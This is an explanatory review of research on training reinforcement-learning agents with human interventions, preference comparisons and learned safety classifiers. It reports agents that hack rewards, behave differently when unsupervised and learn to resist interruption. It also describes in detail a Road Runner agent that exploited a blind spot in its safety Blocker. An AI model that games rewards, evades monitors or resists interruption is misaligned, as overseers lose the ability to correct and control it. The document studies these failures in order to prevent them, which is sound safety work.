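# Reinforcement Learning from Human Guidance, Preference Comparisons and Learned Models of Human Responses

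## What kinds of human input can a learning agent use, and why combine them?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Usually a programmer writes the rule that determines the reward before learning starts, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write that rule well. *Parenting autonomous agents for AI Safety* (2019), a blog post by the London company Faculty, gives the example of a passenger who asks a taxi driver for the fastest route to the airport. The driver already knows not to hit pedestrians or damage the car, but a programmer would have to write those rules out for a machine.

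In reinforcement learning from human guidance, a person called the overseer helps train the agent. The overseer may stop or redirect the agent while it acts, or compare recordings of its behaviour afterwards. The overseer's responses can also be used to train a model that predicts what the overseer would say or do next. Researchers have built systems that use each of these inputs alone and, more recently, several at once.

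### The basic terms, with a small example

At each time step the agent observes a *state* (the situation it is in), takes an *action*, receives a *reward* (a number) and moves to a new state. It chooses actions using its *policy*, π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1.

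*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small test worlds in which the agent gains 50 points for entering the goal cell and loses 1 point on every step, with no discounting. Suppose the same scoring applies to a grid of two rows and four columns, with the agent in the top left corner and the goal in the top right. The agent's policy is to step down from the start, walk right along the bottom row and step up into the goal, but to go straight right from any other cell in the top row. The trip from the start takes five steps, so the return is 50 − 5 = 45.

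The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return for an agent that starts there and follows its policy, so the starting cell has a value of 45. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return for an agent that first takes action a and then follows its policy. If the agent steps right from the start, it then follows its policy along the top row and the trip takes three steps in total, so Q is 47. If it steps left, it bumps into the edge and wastes a step, so Q is 44.

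The *advantage* of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a broad overview of the field, describes it as the benefit of taking one action and then returning to the policy, compared with following the policy throughout. Stepping right has an advantage of +2, stepping down 0 and stepping left −1, although the immediate reward is −1 in all three cases. An overseer who approves of the step right therefore gives the agent information about advantage that the reward for that step would not. Advantage also depends on the policy, so for an agent that already takes the short route, stepping right has an advantage of 0.

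### Imitation learning and distribution shift

The most direct way to use human input is *imitation learning*, in which the overseer performs the task and a supervised learning algorithm trains the policy to predict the overseer's action in each recorded state. Inverse reinforcement learning, a related method, infers a reward function from the demonstrations and then trains the agent to maximise it.

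Both methods need demonstrations, which people sometimes cannot provide. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of robots with many joints and bodies unlike a human's. The difficulty remains for robots that people find hard to operate and for tasks with few skilled experts, according to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026).

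Demonstrations also cover only the states that the demonstrator visited. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those it later encounters. Leike and colleagues illustrate it with a lava lake that the agent learns to cross by a bridge. In the test, the bridge is one cell higher or lower, and an agent that has memorised its route walks into the lava. An imitation learner can also cause a shift through its own errors. One small error takes it to a state slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, where it is more likely to make another error and move further from them. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) warns that any deviation from the human's policy can produce an unsafe action, and that later fine-tuning by reinforcement learning can also introduce catastrophic behaviour.

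*OHP-RL* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, describes a line of work called interactive imitation learning, in which people stay nearby and step in only when the learner reaches problematic or unfamiliar states.

### Intervention, comparison and prediction

An *intervention* is an act by which the overseer blocks or replaces the agent's action before or while the agent carries it out. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) generalizes this idea by placing a "protocol program" between the agent and its environment. The overseer works only through this program, which can alter the states the agent observes, the actions that reach the environment or the rewards that come back. The protocol doesn't require knowledge of the agent's inner workings, so it can be used with any learning algorithm. This also means that the agent cannot ask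 informative questions and the overseer cannot fit the advice to what the agent already knows.

Abel and colleagues give the example of a grid with lava pits, where stepping into a pit loses the agent 200 points. When the agent tries to enter a pit, the overseer blocks the action, tells the agent it is still in the same cell, and sends a reward of −200 or lower. The agent learns from the penalty without touching the lava. The program stores each blocked state-action pair and blocks it automatically from then on, so the overseer can leave once the agent has attempted every catastrophic action once. For worlds too large for such a list, they propose a classifier that learns from the overseer's decisions.

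The overseer's knowledge can be imperfect. Suppose its estimate of every optimal action value is off by at most β. The best action may look up to β worse than it is, and another action up to β better, so the best action's estimate can be at most 2β below the highest estimate. If the overseer blocks only actions whose estimates are more than 2β below the highest, it never blocks the best action, and any action it allows is at most 4β worse than the best one. If estimates are accurate to within 1 point, a single mistake loses at most 4 points, though repeated mistakes can lose more.

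Abel and colleagues tested blocking in a simplified Pong-like game, where they defined excessive paddle speed as a catastrophe. After 400,000 actions, an agent without protection performed almost as well as the protected one, but its total return over the whole period was about five times worse. A program did the blocking instead of a person, so the experiment measures the benefit of perfect intervention but not the human effort required.

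In a *guidance query*, the agent pauses and asks the overseer to choose or approve its next action. The overseer no longer has to watch every step, but the agent must recognise when it needs help.

A *comparison* comes later, when the overseer looks at two *clips*, short recordings of states and actions, and says which is better or that they tie. Comparing clips is much easier than giving a demonstration, since people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not produce. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people typically took only three to five seconds per comparison and judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

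A *human-response model* learns to predict what the overseer would say or do, such as a block, a score or a preference. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes an early example, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), designed for trainers with no programming skill. The trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The model learns to predict these scores from the state and the action, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted score. When the trainer presses nothing, the model does not change, because the trainer may only have stopped paying attention.

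TAMER seeks only the best immediate score from its trainer and ignores the return. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before scoring it. The algorithm must still work out which action the trainer meant to score. In fast tasks, it spreads each score over recent time steps according to human reaction times, and assumes that nobody responds in under 0.2 seconds.

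Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The other methods in the comparison cleared five lines or fewer by then, but after thousands of games the best of them cleared several hundred thousand. Most TAMER trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think the agent could improve further. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, agents trained by nineteen people did better over the first five attempts than a standard algorithm tuned for long runs. After that, the algorithm matched them.

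Later work reduced these limits. *Deep TAMER* (2017) used deep neural networks to handle richer inputs, and after 15 minutes of training, all nine of its agents matched or beat their own trainers at a bowling game. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, describes hybrids that add the environment's reward to the human's, including one that trains a TAMER agent alongside an ordinary reinforcement learning agent and averages their policies.

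| Input | What it tells the agent | When it arrives | Cost to the overseer | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention or guidance query | This action is unacceptable here, or that one is preferable | Before or during the action | Constant watching, or prompt answers to queries | Protect the agent when nobody is available |
| Comparison of clips | This behaviour is better than that | After the behaviour | A few seconds per pair, for hundreds or thousands of pairs | Undo harm in the clip |
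| Human-response model | What the overseer would probably say or do | At any step, once trained | Little beyond the original answers and later corrections | Predict reliably far from its data |

### The problems that motivate a combination

Much of the work on combined inputs started from a list of safety problems. Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, name five, all of which have a test world in the gridworld suite:

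- Unsafe exploration: the agent takes dangerous actions while it searches for good ones, as when a robot that is not waterproof walks into the sea.
- Reward hacking: the agent exploits a flaw in the reward rule, as when a boat that earns points for crossing arrow tiles shuttles over one tile and never finishes a lap.
- Negative side effects: the agent damages something that the reward rule leaves out, as when it pushes a box into a corner from which it cannot move the box back.
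- Resistance to interruption: the agent learns to keep people from stopping it, because a stopped agent cannot reach its goal.
- Changed behaviour when unsupervised: the agent avoids a forbidden shortcut only while a supervisor is there to punish it.

A bad route may earn an agent only slightly more than a good one. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that pushing the box into the corner earns 45 points, while the careful route earns 43. When the supervisor is away, the forbidden shortcut earns 47 points and the longer route earns 41. Leike and colleagues gave each world a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers wanted. The two bad routes earn only 35 and 17 on that score.

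Language models fail in some of the same ways. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of these worlds to four models without describing the goal. All four took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present, and GPT-5-mini averaged 28 visible points but 13 hidden ones. This may be partly because the models did not know the task. When the researchers told one model to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still less than half of the maximum. Training smaller models on the visible reward opened a gap between their visible and hidden scores that had not existed before.

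### Why one kind of input is not enough

Comparisons deal fairly well with side effects and with flaws in a hand-written reward. An overseer who sees the box in the corner prefers the other clip, but by then the agent has already put it there. The usual next step is to fit a *reward model*, a learned function that scores behaviour to match the overseer's judgements, and to train the agent to maximise that score. Frye and Feige object that this does not by itself prevent unsafe exploration, since the agent keeps trying dangerous actions while it optimises. Christiano and colleagues also found that they had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training to stop the agent from exploiting loopholes in the reward model.

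An overseer can intervene before the agent does harm, but only while watching it. Saunders and colleagues had a person watch every frame of an Atari game for 4.5 hours, and estimated that a harder game would take at least a year. Quick reactions are also sometimes not enough. Abel and colleagues point out that a slow car can brake at the last second, but the overseer of a fast one must recognise the danger well before the crash. Blocking actions also teaches the agent little about doing the task well, because an agent can avoid being blocked by standing still and never reaching the goal.

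A human-response model can monitor every step, but it has to learn from interventions, comparisons or scores a person has already supplied. Distribution shift is also nearly inherent, because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns and it reaches states the overseer never judged. Abel and colleagues list this among the unsolved limits of their own classifier, which can prevent every catastrophe only if it recognises every catastrophic action, including kinds absent from its training data.

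The inputs are worth combining because they have different weaknesses. Interventions can prevent harm early on and label dangerous actions for a model to learn from. Comparisons can then teach the agent the difference between tolerable and good behaviour, and the model can extend both kinds of feedback to more steps than a person could watch. But if the model misjudges an unfamiliar state after the overseer has left, a comparison will again come too late to prevent harm.

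Researchers developed these methods separately before combining them. TAMER showed in 2009 that an agent could learn a task from a model of its trainer's scores. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues applied comparisons of clips to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. That same year Abel and colleagues set out the general scheme for blocking actions, which Saunders and colleagues tested with a human overseer and a learned model that imitated the overseer. In 2019 Frye and Feige introduced a single algorithm that combines guidance queries, comparisons and a policy that predicts the overseer's choices. Robot learning has since taken a similar approach. *OHP-RL* describes recent systems in which people intervene while a robot trains by reinforcement learning, so that the robot can explore safely and still improve on the corrections it receives.

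## Can a person, and then a classifier, stop every dangerous action during training?

A person, and then a classifier, can stop every dangerous action during training if the danger is simple. Saunders and colleagues prevented all catastrophes in two Atari games by having a person block dangerous actions at first, then handing over to a classifier trained on that person's decisions. In a third game, with more varied dangers, the classifier missed some of them and the agent learned to exploit one of the classifier's errors. Later methods need fewer labelled examples, but they still depend on someone having seen failures of the right kind.

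### How Human Intervention RL works

Human Intervention RL (HIRL) implements the protocol program of Abel and colleagues with a human overseer. Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car learning to drive may go too slowly for a while, but it may never hit a pedestrian. Nobody has to write down which actions are catastrophic, because the overseer identifies them by blocking them.

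At each time step:

1. The agent observes the state s and proposes an action a.
2. If the overseer judges the action safe in that state, it goes through and the agent receives the usual reward.
3. If the overseer judges it catastrophic, they send a safe action a* to the environment instead and replace the reward with a penalty r*.
4. The program stores s, a and a label that records whether the overseer blocked the action.

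After a few hours the researchers pause training and fit the *Blocker*, a classifier that imitates the overseer, to the stored labels. They hold out some labels to test it. Once it does well on these, the overseer leaves and the Blocker checks every proposed action from then on, even after the agent has mastered the task.

The Blocker is a neural network that gives each state-action pair a score between 0 and 1, and it blocks any action whose score exceeds a threshold. Missing a dangerous action lets a catastrophe happen, while blocking a safe one only removes one of the agent's options. The researchers therefore start with a very low threshold, which blocks many safe actions, and raise it only until the agent can learn the task.

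The Blocker also needs a safe action to replace each one it blocks. Ideally it would learn this from the overseer too, but Saunders and colleagues used simpler rules. In Pong the replacement was always "up". In Space Invaders it was the agent's own action with "fire" removed. In Road Runner the agent received a penalty and had to choose again. The action with the lowest danger score always stayed available so that the agent could not get stuck.

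All three games involved only *locally avoidable* catastrophes, which the overseer can prevent by changing course just before they happen. In Pong, for example, the overseer can move the paddle up when it is about to enter a forbidden zone. Losing a point in Pong is not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent a locally avoidable catastrophe, the overseer has to recognise that danger is close and know one action that averts it, but does not have to play well. In the interview *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders argued that checking whether an action is safe is often easier than specifying the best one.

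### The results in three games

Losing at Atari harms nobody, so the researchers chose which outcomes to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot the barriers that protect it. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases a bird that scores points by eating seed, the agent must not lose a life on the first level. Two of the researchers acted as overseers for about 4.5 hours, with the games slowed down. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours, with the games running at full speed.

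Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents trained under HIRL caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

The Pong Blocker also worked on agents that were not used to train it. Saunders and colleagues tried it on agents with different network designs, one that used a different learning algorithm, and one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents could still master the game. A few hours of one person's work can therefore protect a series of agents, at least when the danger is as easy to recognise as the height of a paddle.

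### Why a penalty alone was not enough

Saunders and colleagues tested a simpler scheme as a baseline. A person blocked the agent's catastrophic actions at first, and afterwards the agent could take them but received a large penalty each time. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe could never raise its total reward. Such a penalty was impossible in Space Invaders because the algorithm reduced every reward to +1 or −1. The baseline agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling toward zero in any of the games.

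One possible reason is that the agent chooses actions at random according to its policy, so it occasionally picks an unlikely one. Another is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new experience. An agent that has learned to avoid the forbidden zone stops collecting examples of the penalty, and further training can then make it forget to avoid the zone.

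To tell these apart, the researchers counted how often a trained HIRL agent in Pong still attempted catastrophes that the Blocker then stopped. They removed the randomness by making the agent always take its most probable action, and stopped the learning by setting the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to zero.

| Choice of action | Attempts per episode while learning | Attempts per episode with learning off |
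|---|---|---|
| Random, following the policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing randomness while the agent was still learning led to more attempts at catastrophic actions, which suggests that randomness was not their main cause. The attempts became rarer only when learning stopped. This shows that continued updates caused most of them, and forgetting is the natural explanation. The policy gives more direct evidence of forgetting, because the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3 after the agent had mastered Pong.

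Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) saw the same pattern outside Atari. In *Look Before You Leap*, they trained simulated robots and found that an unprotected agent kept causing catastrophes after its performance had levelled off. Storing safe and unsafe experiences separately reduced the number of catastrophes.

The Blocker does not forget in this way because nobody updates it after the handover. But this also means its mistakes are never corrected, which caused the problem in Road Runner.

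### How the Road Runner agent got past the Blocker

Road Runner has a known loophole. An agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it can earn more points than on the harder second level. An ordinary agent learns to exploit this by killing itself. The Blocker should have closed the loophole by preventing every death on the first level.

An early version of the Blocker stopped every dangerous action for a long time, but after 16 million frames the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The Blocker presumably misjudged this position because it looks unlike the others in the game.

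The agent found this weakness through random exploration and did not need to know anything about the Blocker. In most places it reached, the Blocker stopped it from dying and it received a penalty, but in the corner it died unhindered and earned extra points. Training therefore made it go to the corner more often. In effect, the agent was searching for inputs that the Blocker got wrong.

A fixed predictor's accuracy on stored examples is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy once an agent trains against it. Suppose a Blocker misses one dangerous action in a thousand. About one in a thousand gets through if the agent proposes dangerous actions at random, but if the agent learns from reward to choose the one the Blocker misses, that action gets through every time. This problem did not arise with the Pong Blocker, probably because the catastrophe depended only on the paddle's height, which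 left few unfamiliar ways to cause it.

Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data, then retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 per frame to the final 0.0001. Many of the early Blocker's errors must therefore have come from the overseers' labeling mistakes. Correcting the labels did not prevent every death.

Saunders and colleagues suggest several periods of human oversight because labels from later in training might help with the distribution shift. In the 2020 interview, Saunders said that a full handover might not be possible in many domains. The person would then have to watch throughout, or return whenever the agent met something new.

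### What the overseer's time costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour with a short formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here C is the total time, t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person must watch for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. Their product, C, is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

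The result was this low because a fresh agent constantly attempts catastrophes. After about 200,000 frames the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days without a break or nearly a year of eight-hour days. Even at 0.1 seconds per judgement, which the researchers treat as the human limit, it would take two weeks without a break.

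So a safer agent makes the Blocker harder to train. HIRL causes part of this problem, because the penalty for each block teaches the agent to stop producing the examples needed to train the Blocker. The problem is worse when the agent learns faster. Starting from a safe policy, though otherwise sensible, has the same drawback.

The examples can also become less varied. In Space Invaders the agent starts on the left of the screen. After the overseer blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed beyond that barrier, where it received no penalties. For many episodes it never went under the other two. The researchers estimated that they would need 70 hours of labelling to see it shoot at all three. They avoided this by starting some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

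Xu and colleagues used the same trick and added another. They sometimes started their simulated robots close to an obstacle, and they hid the penalty for hitting it so that the agent would not learn to stay away too soon. Both tricks make the agent attempt more catastrophes, so they suit a simulator much better than a real car. Oversight took three hours for the simpler tasks and five for a four-legged walker, or roughly 108,000 and 180,000 judgements at about 0.1 seconds each.

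Weaker agents can also help researchers find the situations in which a trained agent fails. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested agents including a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. It fell only once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely for a classifier to learn from. They trained a failure predictor on earlier versions of the humanoid, which fell more often, and used it to choose starting positions for the final agent. From those positions, the final agent typically fell within 33 episodes.

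This works if the weak agent and the strong one fail in similar ways. The Road Runner agent began to use the corner only after 16 million frames, and its early deaths did not adequately prepare the Blocker to recognize this behavior.

### Agents that plan ahead

HIRL used *model-free* agents, which learn from rewards without learning to predict what their actions will do. A *model-based* agent learns to predict the next state and reward, and can use these predictions to plan. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such an agent would provide better training data for a Blocker.

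The agent first learned a model of its environment from 50 episodes of random exploration. For the next 150 episodes, it planned by simulating many random sequences of actions, choosing the one with the highest predicted reward and taking its first action. A model-free agent then learned from the successful episodes before training for another 1,000 episodes. A person blocked unsafe actions only for the first 25 episodes, or up to 1,000 steps, before a Blocker took over.

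The researchers trained Blockers on different amounts of data from Island Navigation, a gridworld by Leike and colleagues in which the agent must reach a goal without entering the water. In the table, accuracy is the share of all actions that the Blocker classified correctly, and recall is the share of dangerous actions that it caught.

| Steps with a human overseer | Accuracy, model-based data | Accuracy, model-free data | Recall, model-based data | Recall, model-free data |
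|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% | 57% | 100% | 98% |
| 750 | 85% | 55% | 92% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 78% | 100% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

The model-based data gave better accuracy at every size. Prakash and colleagues think the planning agent explored more randomly and so showed the Blocker a wider range of situations. They also write that recall was higher on average, but their figures average 98.0% for the model-based data and 98.5% for the model-free data. Blockers trained on the model-based data stopped fewer safe actions, but on average they did not catch a larger share of the dangerous ones.

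With Blockers trained on 1,000 steps, the model-based system caused 22 catastrophes in Island Navigation and the model-free one caused 157. In a simpler grid with fire squares, the numbers were 7 and 54. Planning accounts for much of the difference, since the model-based system did better even without a Blocker, with 100 catastrophes against 188 on the island and 49 against 162 in the grid. The model-based system's island Blocker had caught every dangerous action in its test, yet 22 catastrophes still occurred, so the test probably left out some of what the agent later tried.

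Xu and colleagues used a learned model for a different purpose, to prevent catastrophes that are not locally avoidable. Before each action, their system, MBHI, predicts the next several steps under the current policy, and a group of four Blockers evaluates the predicted states. If the group rates any of these states as too dangerous, a planner takes over and searches for a safer action.

The clearest test used a puck that had to reach a target without touching a forbidden area. One version of the puck could stop at once, while the other had a top speed of 0.025 and could slow down by only 0.002 per step, so a full stop took 13 steps. A version of HIRL with the same Blockers and planner, but without looking ahead, worked with the first puck but failed with the second and in three robot tasks. MBHI, which looks ahead, caused almost no catastrophes with either puck. The two systems also differed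 in their penalties and how they explored, but the contrast between the pucks suggests that looking ahead mattered most.

The look-ahead has to be long enough for the task, and somebody has to know how long that is. Making it longer than necessary brought little further benefit and required more computation. MBHI also relies on the learned model, and it can only detect a danger that its Blockers would detect if the agent were already there.

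### Do newer safety filters need less human data?

Warning systems for narrow tasks need far fewer labelled failures. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) built warning systems for small drones from 25 to 52 unsafe examples. A person watches simulated flights and stops any that become unsafe, and the system stores the state at which each stopped flight ended. In flight, the system raises an alarm when the drone comes within a certain distance of a stored unsafe state. A refined version also measures the distance to known safe states, which reduces false alarms.

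The alarm distance comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past examples to guarantee an error rate. Suppose there are N unsafe states and the user will accept a miss rate of ε. The system measures the distance from each unsafe state to its nearest neighbour among the others and sorts these distances from smallest to largest. The alarm distance is the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 25 examples and an accepted miss rate of 20%, this is the 21st. If future failures come from the same distribution as the stored ones, the system misses at most a fraction ε of them on average.

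The guaranteed miss rate, ε, cannot be lower than 1/(N + 1). With 25 examples, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is about 4%, and guaranteeing one in a thousand takes 999 failures. Someone also has to find those failures. In one of the experiments, the original drone crashed in 52% of its flights, so 25 crashes were easy to collect. If it had crashed once in a thousand flights, collecting 25 crashes would have taken about 25,000 flights. In the labour formula, the method reduces N but does not change ρ.

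The guarantee also assumes that the drone's behaviour stays the same. When Feldman and colleagues set the drone's planner to steer around the suspected unsafe region, it still crashed in 32% of flights. The new crashes clustered near the corners of obstacles, which the region did not cover. This resembles the Road Runner failure, although the drone was not rewarded for crashing. If a planner avoids the region, any crash must happen somewhere the filter classifies as safe. The crash rate fell to 14% when the drone kept its original planner and, whenever it predicted an alarm, switched to a backup that followed earlier safe flights. An agent's behaviour changes during training, so the guarantee weakens as its failures change.

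Other work reduces the amount of labeling needed. *TraCeS* (2025) learns which steps were unsafe from a single human label for a whole run. In its human test, a person marked whether a simulated running robot had fallen within 150 steps, without knowing which method controlled it. TraCeS kept the robot upright more often than two alternatives. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) turns one stop signal per episode into a cost for every step. It learns from recorded data, so nobody has to watch new exploration, but the recordings must already contain the violations.

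When people already supervise a robot, their interventions can serve as labels. *ValueFormer* (2026) trains a failure detector partly on the moments when operators took control. People react late, so the method moves the start of each failure 1.5 seconds earlier. It ignores the few seconds before that when training its yes-or-no failure signal. These labels are noisy, and only 20% of the training frames are labeled this way. People label the rest by hand.

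The datasets are much larger where dangers are more varied. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) trains a monitor that decides whether to step in before a coding agent carries out an action. Its dataset has 6,923 labelled actions, about a third of them from real sessions with developers. Annotators could see how each session turned out, but the monitor must decide without knowing the outcome. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) used 400 sessions of real people browsing with an agent to train models to predict when people would step in. Training made these predictions 61 to 63% more accurate. But people step in for many reasons besides danger, so predicting interventions well is not enough to make a model a safety filter.

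A filter can also be too strict. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) studies filters that work from a learned summary of the robot's situation instead of the raw images. If a safe and an unsafe situation look alike in the summary, a filter that rarely lets failures through must also reject the safe one, whatever threshold it uses. Most such filters also cover only a fixed set of hazards. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a new hazard with an image while the robot is running, without retraining the filter.

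Some recent systems automate most interventions during training, but mainly to save people effort. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model that takes over from a robot arm's policy when the arm's predicted progress stalls. The model finds an earlier attempt that stalled in a similar way and steers the arm towards a more promising state that the earlier attempt went on to reach. Across five tasks, people controlled 14.6% of the training steps instead of 34.3%, and the average success rate rose from 81% to 88%. The model responds to a lack of progress, so it might not stop a robot that is moving quickly towards both its goal and an accident. The follow-up, *UniIntervene++* (2026), keeps human takeover as a safety backstop.

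*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) compares systems in which an operator decides when to take over with systems that use a learned trigger, and concludes that neither has been shown to detect every unsafe state. Fewer takeovers do not necessarily mean less human work, because the operator may spend less time at the controls while other people spend more time labelling outcomes, auditing the system and recalibrating the filter.

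## How do interventions change what the agent learns?

The effect of an intervention depends on the agent's learning rule and on which action the system records. Some algorithms learn as if nobody would intervene again, while others learn to avoid situations in which interventions reduce their reward. An agent that only copies the overseer's corrections cannot outperform the overseer. Robots that also learn from reward have finished some tasks faster than the people who trained them.

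### Which action gets the credit?

Suppose an agent controlling a robot arm proposes moving left, which would knock a cup off a table. The overseer moves the arm right instead, and the cup stays where it is. If the algorithm credits this outcome to the agent's proposal, the agent wrongly learns that moving left is safe. If it credits the action the arm carried out, the agent learns that moving right is safe but learns nothing about moving left.

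*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of methods that automatically replace unsafe actions, lists four ways to record a replacement for the agent to learn from. The system can record the proposed action with the reward that followed, either unchanged or with a penalty added. It can instead record the executed action with its reward, or store both the penalised proposed action and the rewarded executed action. Human Intervention RL penalises the proposed action.

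Crediting the executed action seems natural, but the algorithm also needs an assumption about later steps. An action's value depends on those steps, and the overseer may intervene again during them.

### How learning rules treat later interventions

The standard model of reinforcement learning, the *Markov decision process*, assumes that the environment receives whatever action the agent chooses. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) drops this assumption. Its *modified-action Markov decision process* adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π.

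If nobody intervenes, P_A(a | π, s) is π(a|s). If an overseer forbids some actions, P_A gives them zero probability and scales up the probabilities of the rest. P_A can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who tests the agent in simulation before letting it act. Damaged motors fit the model too, because they make the executed action differ from the chosen one.

Many algorithms learn action values with an update of this form:

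Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γN − Q(s, a)]

Here a is the executed action, r is its reward, α is the learning rate, γ is the discount and N is an estimate of what the next state is worth. Langlois and Everitt compare three ways of choosing N, along with a method that does not use this update:

- *Q-learning* uses the highest action value in the next state, whatever action the agent or overseer then takes.
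- *Virtual Sarsa* uses the value of an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if the overseer replaces that action.
- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the value of the action that actually takes place.
- *Reward maximisation* compares whole policies by the total reward they collect. Evolution strategies, which vary a policy at random and keep the changes that score well, work this way.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arrive at the policy that would be best if nobody intervened. Reward maximisation finds the policy that collects the most reward with the interventions in place. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future interventions but not for any change to the current action, and in some environments it has no stable solution.

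*Off-policy* algorithms can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose, while *on-policy* algorithms learn about the policy they are following. This distinction, which Leike and colleagues had suggested as the dividing line, does not explain the results, because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but still ignores interventions.

A small example shows the effect of N. Suppose reaching a goal is worth 1, and each step multiplies this by a discount of 0.9. Without interference, a short route of four steps is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656, and a long route of six steps is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.531. The overseer never stops the agent on the long route, but stops it just before the last step on half of the short trips. The agent earns nothing on those trips, so the short route is worth 0.5 × 0.656 = 0.328 on average.

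One step from the goal, continuing is worth 0.9 and stopping is worth 0. Q-learning passes back the higher value, 0.9, which the three earlier steps reduce to 0.656. Empirical Sarsa passes back the average of what happened, 0.45, which the same steps reduce to 0.328. The long route is worth 0.531, so Q-learning takes the short route and empirical Sarsa takes the long one. Empirical Sarsa would take the long route whenever the overseer stopped more than 19% of the short trips, since 0.81 × 0.656 is 0.531.

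### When should an agent ignore interventions?

An agent should ignore interventions that are not part of its task. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it does, a person has to shut it down and carry it in. If the robot learns from these interruptions, it has more reason to stay indoors, even though carrying boxes in is more important. Deleting the interrupted episodes from its data does not reliably solve this, because the deletion can itself introduce bias.

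Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy. After a history h, a function I(h) determines whether to interrupt, and an interruption policy π_INT takes over, for example by stopping the robot. The agent's behaviour at time t is then a mixture:

θ_t I(h) π_INT + (1 − θ_t I(h)) π

The number θ_t limits how often an interruption takes effect. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, its own policy π eventually chooses as well as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. Such an agent acts as if nobody would interrupt it again, so it learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

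Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property in finite worlds where the agent can reach every state from every other, provided it keeps exploring. Ordinary Sarsa lacks it, but a simple modification adds it. They also extend the result to an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic, computable environment. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applies the idea to several agents that learn at once.

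The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action, including those that people interrupt, so θ_t has to start below 1 and approach it only gradually. If θ_t is 0.9, the agent carries on one in every ten times someone presses the button. That may be acceptable for a robot in the rain, but not for a car approaching a pedestrian. If the overseer blocks a dangerous action every time, the agent never experiences its result, and the theory no longer predicts what value the agent will give that action.

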